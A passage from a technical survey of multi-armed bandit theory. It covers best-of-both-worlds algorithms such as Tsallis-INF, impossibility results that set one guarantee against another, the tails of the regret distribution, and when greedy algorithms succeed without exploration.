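### Experiments, and how UCB1 and Thompson sampling fail

Zimmert and Seldin compared both versions of Tsallis-INF with UCB1, Thompson sampling, Exp3, EXP3++ and Wei and Luo's log-barrier algorithm. They ran each algorithm 100 times, for ten million rounds each time, and varied the number of arms and the size of the gaps.

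In the stochastic experiment, the best arm had a mean loss of (1 − Δ)/2 and the others (1 + Δ)/2. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, closely followed by the less noisy version of Tsallis-INF, and the ordinary version came third. UCB1, Exp3 and EXP3++ performed about equally, and the log-barrier algorithm was far behind. Another test used a single bad arm and a growing number of copies of the best arm. Having several best arms did not hurt Tsallis-INF in this test, since its regret fell as copies were added.

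In the other main experiment, the gaps were fixed but the mean losses changed. The mean losses of the best arm and the other arms alternated between (0, Δ) and (1 − Δ, 1), and each phase was 1.6 times as long as the one before. UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, even though the same arm was best throughout. The changes hardly affected the other algorithms.

Suppose, for example, that Δ is 0.1, both arms have an average recorded loss of about 0.5, and a phase of low losses begins. If UCB1 plays the bad arm, it incurs losses of about 0.1 and that arm's average falls. The best arm would now lose nothing, but its average stays at 0.5 because UCB1 is not playing it. UCB1 can therefore keep playing the bad arm for most of the phase. Thompson sampling has the same problem because it also treats old and new observations as draws from one distribution. Importance weighting avoids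 the problem by estimating each arm's total loss over all rounds, including those in which the learner did not play it.

The experiment shows that these two algorithms can fail even when the best arm never changes. It used long phases and large swings, so other drifts in the means may be less harmful.

### Combining both regimes with a first-order bound

Tsallis-INF's learning rate depends only on the round number, so its adversarial bound does not improve when L* is small. In October 2026, Zhang showed that the algorithm with the √(K L*) bound also has stochastic regret of order Σ log T/Δ when the best arm is unique. Earlier algorithms that combined a first-order bound with logarithmic stochastic regret had an extra logarithmic factor in the first-order term.

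Zhang's algorithm uses the regulariser of Tsallis-INF with the learning rate

η_t = 1/√(K + the learner's total loss before round t).

This change is not enough by itself. An arm with probability x and a loss of 1 adds x to the learner's expected loss, but its contribution to the stability term is proportional to √x. For x = 0.0001, √x is 100 times as large as x, so the learner's loss does not bound the stability term.

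The algorithm therefore computes the probabilities x(a) as before but draws its arm from a different distribution,

q(a) = max(0, x(a)/Z − 4η√x(a)),

where Z is the number between 0 and 1 that makes these probabilities add up to one. Finding Z is the fixed-point step, and a simple bisection search is enough. The new distribution takes probability away from unlikely arms and may temporarily give them none. The loss estimate for the chosen arm is ℓ/(q + 2η√x) instead of ℓ/q. It is slightly too low on average but much less noisy when q is small.

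Together, the bias and the noise now add at most about 4η√K times the learner's loss to the regret. The regret is therefore of order √K/η + η√K(L* + R), and the adaptive learning rate reduces this to √(K L*) + K.

In the stochastic regime, Zhang adapts the self-bounding proof by replacing 1/t with η² times the round's loss. Each such term is the round's loss divided by the sum of K and all previous losses, so the terms add up to at most 2 ln T. The proof gives a coefficient above 2,000 for Σ log T/Δ, so the stochastic bound exceeds T in the running example with gaps of 0.1.

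### Delayed feedback, networks and sets of actions

Test-and-switch algorithms are still useful when feedback arrives late. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025) adapted SAPO to this case in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*. Their algorithm keeps playing the arms it has rejected, but halves an arm's probability after each uneventful phase. It doubles the probability if the arm's losses appear to have fallen since its rejection, and switches to an adversarial method if this happens too many times.

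If the delays add up to D, the adversarial regret is of order √(KT log T) + √D. In the stochastic regime, delays add only a term of order σ log K times the average gap, where σ is the largest number of losses outstanding at any time. Ignoring constants, this term is about 200 with ten arms, nine gaps of 0.1 and σ = 1,000, while the corresponding term for the best earlier algorithm for both regimes is about 39,000.

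Qiu, Zhang and Cesa-Bianchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits*, reduce learning on a network to learning with delays. Each of N learners observes only its own losses but tries to minimise the average loss across the network. The learners keep their probabilities fixed for a block of rounds while they exchange the previous block's estimates with their neighbours, so slow communication becomes a delay of one block. With a regulariser that combines those of Exp3 and Tsallis-INF, the adversarial regret is of order √(T/√ρ) + √(KT/N), up to logarithms and a smaller term, where ρ measures how well connected the network is. The stochastic regret grows as (log T)², and it is not known whether this is the best possible rate.

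In a combinatorial semi-bandit, the learner picks a set of items, such as the headlines on a page, and sees the loss of each item in the set. *Efficient Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Li, Aleksić and colleagues, 2025) gives the first best-of-both-worlds algorithm for the version with contexts. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm's regret grows as √T for adversarial losses and as log T for random losses with limited corruption. When the learner may choose any set of a given size, the paper also reduces the main computation in each round from an optimisation over all K items to solving an equation with one unknown.

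Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, add a guarantee against doing much worse than a policy already in use. Their algorithm, DUET, mixes this baseline with a learner and gives the learner more weight once there is evidence that it is doing better. Regret against the baseline grows as log T. Regret against the best fixed set grows as √T times logarithmic factors in the adversarial regime and as a power of log T in the stochastic regime. DUET requires the baseline to include every item with positive probability. Hu and colleagues prove that without this condition, logarithmic regret against the baseline can force regret of order T/log T against the best set.

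## What an adaptive guarantee costs

Tsallis-INF has near-optimal pseudo-regret for both random and adversarial losses, and the only tradeoff is a larger constant. Many other pairs of guarantees conflict, as the earlier impossibility results on loss range and on an always-best arm show. Most of the conflicts below have a common cause. A learner with very low regret in one environment rarely plays the arms that are bad there. If it is actually in a different environment where one of those arms is the best, it has little evidence of that.

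### High-probability regret against an adversary

Auer and Chiang, who introduced SAPO, also proved an impossibility theorem. Suppose a learner's stochastic pseudo-regret is at most C(log T)^β, with β < 2, on every two-armed problem with a gap of 1/8. Then for any α < 1 and ε > 0, and for large enough T, the learner's regret on some fixed loss sequence is at least about T^α/8 with probability at least about 1/(16T^ε). The optimal stochastic rate has β = 1, so a learner that achieves it cannot also guarantee regret of order √T with high probability on every fixed loss sequence.

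In the proof, arm 1 always has a loss of 1/2, and arm 2 has a loss of 1 with probability 5/8 and 0 otherwise. The rounds are split into phases, the first of length T^α and each later one three times as long as the one before. There are on the order of log T phases, and the learner plays arm 2 only about (log T)^β times in total, so in some phase it plays arm 2 only about (log T)^(β−1) times on average.

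From the start of that phase, the adversary lowers arm 2's loss probability to 3/8. The learner fails to detect the change during the phase with probability about exp(−c(log T)^(β−1)) for some constant c. When β < 2, this probability is larger than T^(−ε) for large T. A learner that misses the change loses 1/8 per round for the whole phase. The earlier phases together are only half as long, so its advantage over arm 2 in those phases does not make up for this loss.

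The theorem is consistent with the positive results for pseudo-regret because regret can be negative. Suppose arm 2 improves after 250,000 of a million rounds, and that over all rounds arm 1 loses 500,000 and arm 2 about 437,500. A learner that starts on arm 1 and switches to arm 2 as soon as it improves loses about 406,250, so its regret is −31,250. A learner that never switches has a regret of 62,500. A learner that misses the change in 5% of runs and switches immediately in the rest has an average regret of about −26,600, which satisfies any pseudo-regret bound even though its regret is 62,500 in one run in twenty.

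SAPO's analysis relies on this compensation, and an adaptive adversary can remove it. Once the learner has played arm 2 more than a few times in the critical phase, the adversary makes that arm bad again. The learner then gains almost nothing from noticing the improvement, but still incurs as much regret as before if it misses it. Auer and Chiang show that expected regret against such an adversary is at least of order T^(α−ε).

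Avoiding this multiplies stochastic regret by about log T, which is 14 for a million rounds. SAO's stochastic regret grows as (log T)², and its adversarial regret is of order √T with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. Hu and colleagues note that the impossibility result does not automatically apply to DUET's guarantees, because the comparator, the adversary and the rates would all have to match.

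### When only the final choice counts

In best-arm identification, the learner experiments for T rounds and then recommends one arm. It is judged only on the probability of recommending the wrong arm, not on the rewards it collects during the experiment. When an adversary sets the rewards, the right arm is the one with the highest total reward over the T rounds.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Best of both worlds*, compare three measures of difficulty. The results date from 2018, and the 2026 version adds computer-checked proofs. Let Δ(k) be the k-th smallest gap, where the best arm's gap is its lead over the runner-up, so Δ(1) = Δ(2). The measures are

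H_SR = max_k k/Δ(k)²

H_BOB = (1/Δ(1)) · max_k k/Δ(k)

H_UNIF = K/Δ(1)².

The error probability after T rounds falls roughly as exp(−T/H), so the learner needs on the order of H rounds. H_SR applies to algorithms that assume random rewards and drop bad arms early. H_UNIF applies to a learner that picks arms uniformly at random throughout, which is the best possible approach against the hardest adversary. Such an adversary can let a neglected arm catch up in the second half, so a small difference in the first half determines which arm is best overall, and the learner must measure every arm accurately from the beginning.

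H_BOB measures the difficulty of a problem with random rewards when the learner must also be reliable against an adversary. It always lies between H_SR and H_UNIF. For example, suppose there are 200 arms, with Δ(1) = 0.01 and Δ(k) = 0.01·√(k/2) for the rest, so the largest gap is 0.1. H_SR is then 20,000, H_BOB is 200,000 and H_UNIF is 2,000,000. Robustness makes the random problem ten times as hard, but a robust learner can still do ten times better than uniform play. If all the gaps are equal, the three measures coincide and robustness adds no difficulty. It also adds none, up to logarithmic factors, if the gaps grow in proportion to k, although uniform play is then K/2 times worse than necessary.

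The lower bound compares a random environment with an adversarial one. Choose the k that maximises k/Δ(k). Among the arms ranked from about k/2 to k, there is one that the learner plays at most 2t/k times on average in the first t rounds. In the random environment, this arm is the best by a small margin. The adversary instead makes it worse by about Δ(k) for the first 2TΔ(1)/Δ(k) rounds and then copies the random environment. This early deficit is large enough that another arm has the highest total. Only early plays of the neglected arm can reveal the difference, and they provide evidence of order

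(2/k) · (2TΔ(1)/Δ(k)) · Δ(k)² = 4T/H_BOB.

If the learner's error probability in the random environment is much smaller than this evidence allows, the learner will often recommend the same arm against the adversary, where that arm is wrong. Its error probability against the adversary is then at least 1/16, by the theorem.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' algorithm, P1, matches H_BOB up to logarithmic factors. It ranks the arms by their importance-weighted totals and plays the k-th with probability proportional to 1/k. With 200 arms, the top-ranked arm gets 17% of the plays and the last gets 0.085%, compared with 0.5% each under uniform play. The extra plays reduce the noise in the estimates for the leading arms, which are the hardest to separate. Every arm still gets at least a sixth of the plays it would get under uniform play, so P1 needs about six times as many rounds for the same adversarial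 guarantee.

### Favouring one arm

The earlier example of a news site that protects its current headline is one point on a frontier. Let B(a) be the learner's worst-case pseudo-regret measured against arm a. In *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, Lattimore proves that for Gaussian noise a set of such values is achievable, up to constant factors, when every arm satisfies

B(a) ≥ min(T, Σ_{b≠a} T/B(b)).

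Every learner must satisfy the same condition, again up to constants and an additive term of order K.

The condition reflects the regret the learner incurs by checking the other arms. To keep its regret against arm b within B(b), the learner has to find b whenever b is the best arm by more than about ε = 4B(b)/T. That takes on the order of 1/ε² plays of b. If b is instead worse than the favoured arm by ε, these plays add about 1/ε, or T/(4B(b)), to the regret against the favoured arm. Adding these terms over all the other arms gives the sum in the condition.

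With ten arms and a million rounds, treating all arms alike gives a regret bound of 3,000 for each. Reducing one arm's bound to 1,000 raises the other nine to 9,000 each if they are kept equal. If they are allowed to differ, they can range from about 2,800 to 25,500. Reducing the favoured arm's bound to 100 raises the others to 90,000 each, and reducing it to 9 raises them to a million, which guarantees nothing because it equals the number of rounds.

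With full feedback, a learner can favour one arm with only a modest increase in regret against the others. If it assigns prior weight ρ(a) to arm a, it can have regret of order √(T ln(1/ρ(a))) against that arm. Suppose there are ten arms and T = 1,000,000 rounds, and the favoured arm has weight 1 − 1/T while the other nine share the rest equally. The regret is then of order 1 against the favoured arm and about 4,000 against each of the others, compared with about 1,500 against every arm under equal weights.

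### Unknown causal structure

The same trade-off appears when a learner tries to exploit structure that may not exist. For example, a doctor might choose among 1,000 treatment plans and record, a week later, which of ten ranges each patient's blood pressure falls in. If the plans affect recovery only through blood pressure, the environment is conditionally benign, meaning that the distribution of the reward does not depend on the action given the recorded range. A learner that knows how likely each plan is to produce each range then has to learn only ten recovery rates.

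An algorithm called C-UCB uses this structure to reduce regret from √(KT) to √(ZT), up to logarithms, where Z is the number of possible observations. But if the plans also affect recovery in other ways, its regret can be linear. Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Causal Bandits*, determine what a learner can achieve if it does not know which case it faces. Let R₁ be its worst-case regret in conditionally benign environments and R₂ its worst-case regret in all environments. Apart from learners with linear R₂, every learner must have

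R₁R₂ of order KT or more,

and any pair that satisfies this is achievable up to logarithms, as long as R₁ ≥ √(ZT) and R₂ ≥ √(KT).

In the medical example with a million patients, √(ZT) is about 3,160 and √(KT) is about 31,600. Achieving the lower figure when the structure is present raises R₂ to about 316,000, while keeping R₂ at 31,600 means giving up any worst-case benefit from the structure.

The argument for a favoured arm also explains this product. Suppose one action leads to a good observation and all the others lead to an observation whose mean reward is lower by ε. This environment is conditionally benign. In a rival environment, one of the other actions has a higher mean reward than is usual for its observation, which makes it the best action by ε. Ruling out every such rival takes about K/ε² plays that each lose ε, which adds about K/ε to the regret. Setting ε to about R₂/T gives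 R₁ of order KT/R₂.

The matching algorithm, dynamic balancing, runs C-UCB and ordinary UCB together, letting one of them choose the action in each round to keep their assumed regret bounds in balance. It drops an algorithm whose rewards are too low for its assumed bound to hold. An earlier method, HAC-UCB, switched permanently to UCB after a failed test and had a worst-case bound of order T^(3/4). Dynamic balancing has the same rate as HAC-UCB in benign environments, and its worst-case regret is of order √T for fixed K and Z.

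Ashok Cutkosky and colleagues designed dynamic balancing in 2021 as a general way to choose between algorithms when the right model class is unknown. Liu and colleagues conclude that no general method can substantially improve on dynamic balancing's guarantee, because doing so would violate their lower bound. They also prove that a learner with no knowledge of how actions affect the observations cannot use the causal structure to improve its worst-case rate.

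### Rare runs with very large regret

Pseudo-regret is an average over runs, and a good average can hide a few disastrous ones. For a single run in the stochastic regime, let R be Σ_a Δ(a)N_T(a) without the expectation. If its mean is of order log T, Markov's inequality says that R exceeds x with probability at most of order (log T)/x. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, show that asymptotically optimal algorithms come close to this limit. For Gaussian losses and many other continuous distributions,

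P(R > x) ≈ 1/x

for x between a small power of T and a constant fraction of T, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power. The average of R² then grows roughly at least as fast as T. The standard deviation is therefore of order √T or more, although the mean grows only as log T.

Such runs usually begin with bad luck on the best arm. Suppose its early losses look like draws from a distribution with mean m, which is worse than the mean of the second-best arm. An asymptotically optimal algorithm then plays it only about ln T/KL(m, second) times and neglects it for the rest of the run. The probability that the best arm produces such a record by chance is about

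T^(−KL(m, best)/KL(m, second)).

For Gaussian losses, the ratio in the exponent is ((d + Δ)/d)², where d is the distance from m to the second-best arm's mean. When the gap Δ is 0.1 and d is 2, the ratio is 1.10, and it approaches 1 as d grows. Lucky draws from a bad arm are much less dangerous, because the luck would have to last for most of the run.

The tail is lighter for binary outcomes. A headline's worst possible record is no clicks, so with click rates of 12% and 10% the exponent is ln 0.88/ln 0.90, or 1.21. Over a million visitors, the better headline would have to go about 131 showings without a click, which has a probability of one in 19 million. Heavy tails are therefore not much of a danger in this example if the model is right.

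*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the exact result for binary outcomes to any known finite set of possible rewards. When rewards are known only to lie in an interval, the paper's upper bound on the regret tail is about 1/x, but its lower bound can be smaller.

Algorithms designed for the worst case can have bad runs too. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* shows that if m of K arms tie for best, then for any learner with near-minimax expected regret there is an environment where its regret R reaches order √T with probability of order (K − m)/K, up to logarithmic factors. When nine of ten arms are optimal, average regret is low because bad runs are less common, but regret in those runs is still of order √T.

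### Misjudging the noise

A wrong model makes the tail of the regret distribution heavier. If an optimal UCB algorithm for Gaussian losses assumes a variance of σ² and the true variance is σ₀², P(R > x) falls only as x^(−σ²/σ₀²). Expected regret then grows at nearly √T or faster when the true variance is twice the assumed one, and at nearly T^0.9 or faster when it is ten times as large. Correlation between successive losses has a similar effect. Sub-Gaussian losses have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Fan and Glynn cite a 2021 result by Kumar Ashutosh and colleagues that no algorithm can guarantee logarithmic regret for such losses without a known bound on their scale.

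More exploration makes large regret less likely but raises expected regret, and Fan and Glynn determine this tradeoff exactly. If a UCB algorithm explores 1 + b times as much, the probability that its regret exceeds x falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)). Conversely, any learner with such a tail in every environment must have expected regret of at least 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins bound. Doubling the expected regret therefore improves the tail from 1/x to 1/x². In the Gaussian case, doubling the exploration has the same effect as assuming twice the variance.

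### The three-way trade-off

A learner has to give up logarithmic regret to make large regret exponentially unlikely. In *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023) consider learners whose expected regret is of order T^α in the worst case and T^β in any fixed environment, up to logarithms, with α between 1/2 and 1 and β between 0 and α. The table gives the best possible order of −ln P(R > x) for large x, again up to logarithms.

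| Environment | T known in advance | T unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case for each T and x | min(x/T^(1−α), T^β) | min(x/T^(1−α), x^β) |
| Fixed | T^β | x^β |

The lower bound compares two environments, as in the Lai–Robbins proof. The same arm is bad in the first environment and the best in the second. If the learner's expected regret in the first is R, then R limits how much evidence it collects about the arm before giving up on it. In the second, the learner therefore gives up on the arm by mistake with probability at least exp(−cR) for some constant c. If R is logarithmic in T, this bound is a negative power of T.

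A learner that doesn't know T has a heavier regret tail in a fixed environment because it explores less at the beginning. After on the order of x rounds, it has done only about x^β of exploration, but a mistake can already produce a regret of x.

With α = β = 1/2, the learner keeps the √T worst-case rate and has an exponentially light tail, but loses only the logarithmic rate for fixed environments. For a million rounds and x = 100,000, the worst-case entry in the table is 100, so the probability that regret exceeds x is of order e^(−100), ignoring constants.

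Smaller values of β keep more of the benefit of large gaps, but regret can still be high. Simchi-Levi and colleagues attain the known-T rates with a version of Successive Elimination whose confidence widths are initially about T^(β/2) times the usual ones. Its expected regret is of order T^β Σ log T/Δ. In the running example with gaps of 0.1, β = 0.2 raises this from 1,240 to about 19,700, well above √(KT). But for any β > 0, misjudging the noise variance affects only the constants in the regret, not its growth rate.

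### Tails in reinforcement learning

Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar change to UCBVI. Here T counts episodes and gap* is the smallest positive gap of any action in any state. Their exploration bonus after n visits is proportional to

√((½S ln 2 + μT^α)/n),

where μ > 0 and α between 0 and 1 are settings. (This α is not the worst-case exponent above.) The usual bonus has a logarithm of T in place of T^α.

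Expected regret is at most of order H³SA(S + T^α)/gap*, up to logarithms. Above that level, the bound on the probability that regret exceeds x first falls like a Gaussian tail, as exp(−x²/(H³T)), up to constants and logarithms in the exponent. Once x reaches about H^(3/2)T^((1+α)/2), the bound is dominated by a remainder of SAHT·exp(−2μT^α), which accounts for runs in which the estimated transitions are badly wrong. A larger α makes these runs less likely but raises the bound on expected regret. Khodadadian and Moharrami prove similar bounds for an optimistic form of Q-learning, which estimates action values without a model of the transitions.

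The constants are large. With 100 states, ten actions, ten steps per episode and a gap of 0.1, the Gaussian part of the bound starts at a regret of about 46 billion, even if μT^α is only 1. Regret is at most ten per episode, so the bound is uninformative for the first 4.6 billion episodes.

### Which guarantees are compatible

The table leaves out constants and, except where they are the price, logarithmic factors.

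| Desired guarantee | Combined with | Compatible? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic pseudo-regret of order log T | Adversarial pseudo-regret of order √(KT) | Yes | Constants only |
| Stochastic pseudo-regret of order log T | Adversarial regret of order √T with high probability | No | An extra factor of log T in the stochastic regime |
| Fastest best-arm identification for random rewards | Optimal error rate against an adversary | Depends on the gaps | H_BOB/H_SR times as many rounds, up to √(K/2) |
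| Worst-case regret B against one arm, with B below √(KT) | Worst-case regret √(KT) against the others | No | About KT/B against some other arm |
| Regret √(ZT) with causal structure, with Z much smaller than K | Regret √(KT) without it | No | The product of the two must be at least KT |
| The Lai–Robbins constant, Gaussian losses | P(R > x) falling faster than 1/x | No | 1 + b times the regret for a tail of x^(−(1+b)) |
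| Worst-case regret of order √T | Exponentially light tail | Yes | Regret of order T^β, not log T, in fixed environments |

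## When a learner can do without deliberate exploration

The algorithms in the earlier sections all spend some rounds on actions that look inferior. A greedy algorithm never does this, because it always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. (Most of the work in this section uses rewards instead of losses.)

Deliberate exploration has drawbacks that regret does not measure. It gives today's patient a treatment that looks worse so that later patients can benefit. On a shopping site, users may refuse to try badly reviewed products. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, point out that the greedy algorithm describes how such users behave if each reads all the earlier reviews and picks the product that looks best.

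### How a greedy learner gets stuck

Suppose arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.6 and arm 2 with probability 0.5, and the learner starts by trying each arm once. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, arm 1 fails and arm 2 succeeds. The learner then plays arm 2 forever, just as the news site in the first example kept showing headline A, and adds 0.1 to its regret each round. Expected regret is at least about 0.02T, or 20,000 over a million rounds, while the worst-case scale √(KT) is about 1,400.

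More initial data makes this failure less likely but does not rule it out. If the learner tries each arm ten times, then in 5.5% of runs arm 1 succeeds at most three times. Independently, arm 2's average stays above 0.3 from its tenth play onwards in at least 78% of runs, by a standard bound on random walks. The learner therefore abandons the better arm for good in at least 4% of runs, so its expected regret still grows linearly.

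### How varied contexts explore for the learner

In a linear contextual bandit, the learner sees a context before each action, which is a vector X of d numbers, such as a patient's test results. Arm i has an unknown vector β_i, and its mean reward is the inner product X·β_i. The greedy algorithm estimates each β_i by least squares from the rounds in which it played arm i, then plays the arm with the highest predicted reward for the current context.

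In a simple example, the greedy algorithm chooses between two treatments using each patient's test result x, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The mean benefits are b₁x and b₂x. The algorithm picks treatment 1 whenever its estimate of (b₁ − b₂)x is positive. This is true for half of the patients, however wrong the estimates are, so both treatments keep producing data.

This no longer works if each treatment also has a constant effect, so that the benefits are a₁ + b₁x and a₂ + b₂x. An unlucky start can make the estimate of a₁ so low that treatment 1 looks worse for every possible x. The greedy algorithm then never tries it again.

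Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, turn this idea into a condition called covariate diversity. It requires a number λ₀ > 0 such that

E[(w·X)² · 1{u·X ≥ 0}] ≥ λ₀ for every unit vector w and every vector u,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. With two arms, the greedy algorithm plays arm 1 when u·X is positive, where u is the difference between its two estimated vectors. The condition therefore means that, whatever the current estimates, the contexts in which it plays an arm still vary in every direction w.

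In the example without constant effects, λ₀ is 1/6. Including a constant effect means adding a feature equal to 1 to every context, so some u makes u·X negative for all contexts, which violates the condition. The condition holds for contexts drawn uniformly from a region around the origin, for Gaussian contexts centred at zero and cut off at some maximum size, and for features that are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability.

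Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's regret is of order log T if there are two arms, the contexts are independent draws from a distribution with covariate diversity, and near-ties are rare. The last assumption, called a margin condition, is that the two mean rewards differ by at most κ with probability at most C₀κ, for some constant C₀.

Each arm collects varied data at a constant rate, so the errors in the estimates shrink as 1/√t. The greedy algorithm can therefore pick the wrong arm only if the mean rewards differ by at most order 1/√t, which happens with probability of the same order. A mistake adds regret of at most that order, so the expected regret in round t is of order 1/t, and the total over T rounds is of order log T. Alexander Goldenshluger and Assaf Zeevi proved in 2013 that no algorithm can do better than order log T in this setting. Without the margin condition,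 regret can be of order √T.

The bound grows as 1/λ₀², so contexts that barely vary in some direction give a weak guarantee. The restriction to two arms also matters, because with three arms the learner plays an arm only when its estimated reward is higher than both of the others, and bad estimates can mean that no context meets this condition. Bastani and colleagues show that, with more arms or without covariate diversity, the greedy algorithm still succeeds in some fraction of runs. That fraction is larger with less noise, fewer arms or more initial data.

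### Starting greedy and testing for trouble

A learner may not know whether its contexts vary enough. Greedy-First, also by Bastani and colleagues, runs the greedy algorithm for t₀ rounds and then checks after every round whether

Σ (w·X)² ≥ λ₀t/4 for every arm and every unit vector w,

where the sum runs over the contexts in which it has played that arm. If the check fails, Greedy-First switches permanently to an algorithm that forces some plays of every arm.

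The rule works because the proof of the log T rate uses covariate diversity only to establish this inequality. The estimates improve fast enough whenever the inequality holds. Greedy-First therefore has regret of order log T for any number of arms, even without covariate diversity. This bound still requires the margin condition, and each arm must either be clearly best for a varied set of contexts or clearly worse than another arm in every context.

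With two arms and covariate diversity, a long enough t₀ makes an unnecessary switch unlikely. In the example with λ₀ = 1/6, the theorem bounds that probability below 0.2% when t₀ = 3,000. An arm that is never the best choice always triggers the switch eventually, since a learner with logarithmic regret must play it less and less often. The operator can then drop the arm instead of exploring it.

Bastani and colleagues ran simulations with two arms, three features and 10,000 rounds. When covariate diversity held, the greedy algorithm had the lowest regret, and Greedy-First never switched to forced exploration. When they added a constant term, the greedy algorithm's average regret grew linearly and Greedy-First did best. It switched in 69 of 1,000 runs in one version of this test and 139 in another. In most of the runs where it didn't switch, forced exploration would have been wasted.

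Bastani and colleagues also tested the algorithms on four medical datasets. On the one about doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the greedy algorithm had the lowest regret even though it never gave any patient the high dose. Few patients needed that dose, and all wrong doses counted equally. They write that the greedy algorithm would have lost its lead over a longer horizon, and would have done poorly if mistakes on high-dose patients had counted for more.

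### Smoothed analysis

Covariate diversity concerns contexts drawn independently from one fixed distribution. At the other extreme, an adversary could choose every context to prevent the greedy algorithm from learning. Smoothed analysis lies between the two, with an adversary choosing the input and a small random perturbation then changing it. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced the method in 2004 to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice, although it takes exponential time on some inputs. A small perturbation of such an input usually produces one that the algorithm solves quickly.

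*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to a learner that chooses among k options, such as loan applicants, in each round. Each option has its own context vector. The adversary picks these vectors, each of length at most 1, and may base them on everything that has happened so far. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is then added to every coordinate.

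If all the options share one unknown vector β, the greedy algorithm needs no initial data. Its regret is at most of order √(Td)/σ², up to logarithmic factors, because every choice gives information about β. The guarantee weakens as the perturbations shrink. With five features, a million rounds and σ = 0.1, the formula gives about 224,000, so the bound is informative only for long runs. Under this model, unlike under covariate diversity, one option can be the best in every round.

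If each option has its own β_i, the greedy algorithm learns nothing about options it does not choose, so it needs some initial observations of each. The number that Kannan and colleagues require hardly depends on T but grows in proportion to 1/σ¹², which is a trillion when σ = 0.1.

They also prove that some initial data is necessary. Their example has one feature and two arms whose true coefficients are both 1. The contexts centre on 1 for arm 1 and on 1 − 1/√n for arm 2, where n is the number of initial observations of each arm. The errors in the initial estimates are of order 1/√n, so arm 1 looks worse with constant probability. If the perturbations are much smaller than 1/√n, they almost never reverse this ranking, and regret grows linearly. For σ = 0.01 and a million rounds, ten observations per arm are too few.

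A regret of order √T is the best possible in the worst case, but this bound doesn't show how the greedy algorithm compares with an exploring one on a particular problem. *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) shows that the greedy algorithm's regret matches that of any other algorithm up to logarithmic factors, under somewhat different assumptions. All the options share one vector β, drawn from a prior distribution, the contexts come from a fixed distribution before the perturbation, and the greedy algorithm updates its estimates in small batches. The result holds for each prior and context distribution, with regret averaged over the prior.

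The proof uses the greedy algorithm's data to simulate the algorithm it is compared with. Because rewards are linear in the context, a weighted sum of rewards from a batch with varied contexts can have the same mean as the reward for an option that the greedy algorithm did not choose. If each simulated round takes Y real rounds, then after t rounds the greedy algorithm has at least as much information as the other algorithm has after t/Y rounds. The greedy algorithm also uses that information to maximize its expected immediate reward.

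Raghavan and colleagues also show that if each of the K options receives an independent perturbation, regret over T rounds is at most of order K^(2/3)·T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. With two options and a million rounds, K^(2/3)·T^(1/3) is about 160, while √T is 1,000. Independent perturbations change the differences between options, which makes near-ties rare. If all the options receive the same perturbation, their differences stay the same, and every algorithm has regret of order √T on some problems.

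These results average over the prior, so the greedy algorithm could still do badly for an unlikely β. The bounds of Kannan and colleagues hold for every β.

### Exactly when the greedy algorithm succeeds

Slivkins and colleagues settle when a learner can do without deliberate exploration in structured bandits with finitely many arms and candidate environments. The learner knows a finite class of functions, each of which assigns a mean reward to every arm. One function in the class, f*, is true. In each round, the greedy algorithm fits a function from the class to the data by least squares and plays that function's best arm.

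A problem is self-identifiable if the mean reward of each suboptimal arm is enough to show that the arm is suboptimal. Formally, let f* be the true reward function. For every suboptimal arm a and every function f in the class with f(a) = f*(a), arm a is also suboptimal under f. If this fails, the class contains a decoy, a function whose best arm is suboptimal under f* but has the same mean reward under both functions. Once the learner settles on that arm, its observations agree with the decoy, so it has no reason to switch.

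The greedy algorithm has sublinear regret for any initial data if and only if the problem is self-identifiable, meaning that any function in the class that gives a suboptimal arm its true mean also makes that arm suboptimal. Let f* be the true reward function, and let Γ be the smallest non-zero difference between f*(a) and f(a) over all arms a and all functions f in the class. If a self-identifiable problem has K arms, regret over T rounds is at most of order (K/Γ)² log T, plus the number of initial rounds. This is because, after enough plays of a suboptimal arm, any function that fits the data well must give that arm its true mean, so the arm is not the best one under that function.

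If there is a decoy and the initial data consists of one sample per arm, the greedy algorithm has a positive probability of playing the decoy's best arm forever. This happens when the first samples from the other arms fall close to the decoy's predictions and the average reward from the decoy's best arm stays close to that arm's true mean.

The earlier advertising example, where θ is the average return that advertising adds, provides one case of each kind. If θ is negative, advertising is the bad arm, and knowing its return is enough to reject it, so the problem is self-identifiable and the greedy algorithm succeeds. If θ is positive, not advertising is the bad arm, but the company learns nothing about θ from its known profit, so it may stop advertising permanently after a poor first result. The condition for bounded regret, by contrast, holds when θ is positive.

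Most standard structures have decoys. For example, suppose the arms of a linear bandit are the vectors (±1, ±1) and the true θ is (0.75, 0.5). The best arm is (1, 1), with a mean reward of 1.25, and arm (1, −1) has a mean reward of 0.25. Under the decoy θ′ = (0.15, −0.1), arm (1, −1) still has a mean reward of 0.25 but is the best arm. Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost all linear bandit problems have decoys when θ takes values on a grid. They obtain similar results for polynomial rewards and for Lipschitz rewards, where similar arms have similar means but no formula relates the means of dissimilar arms.

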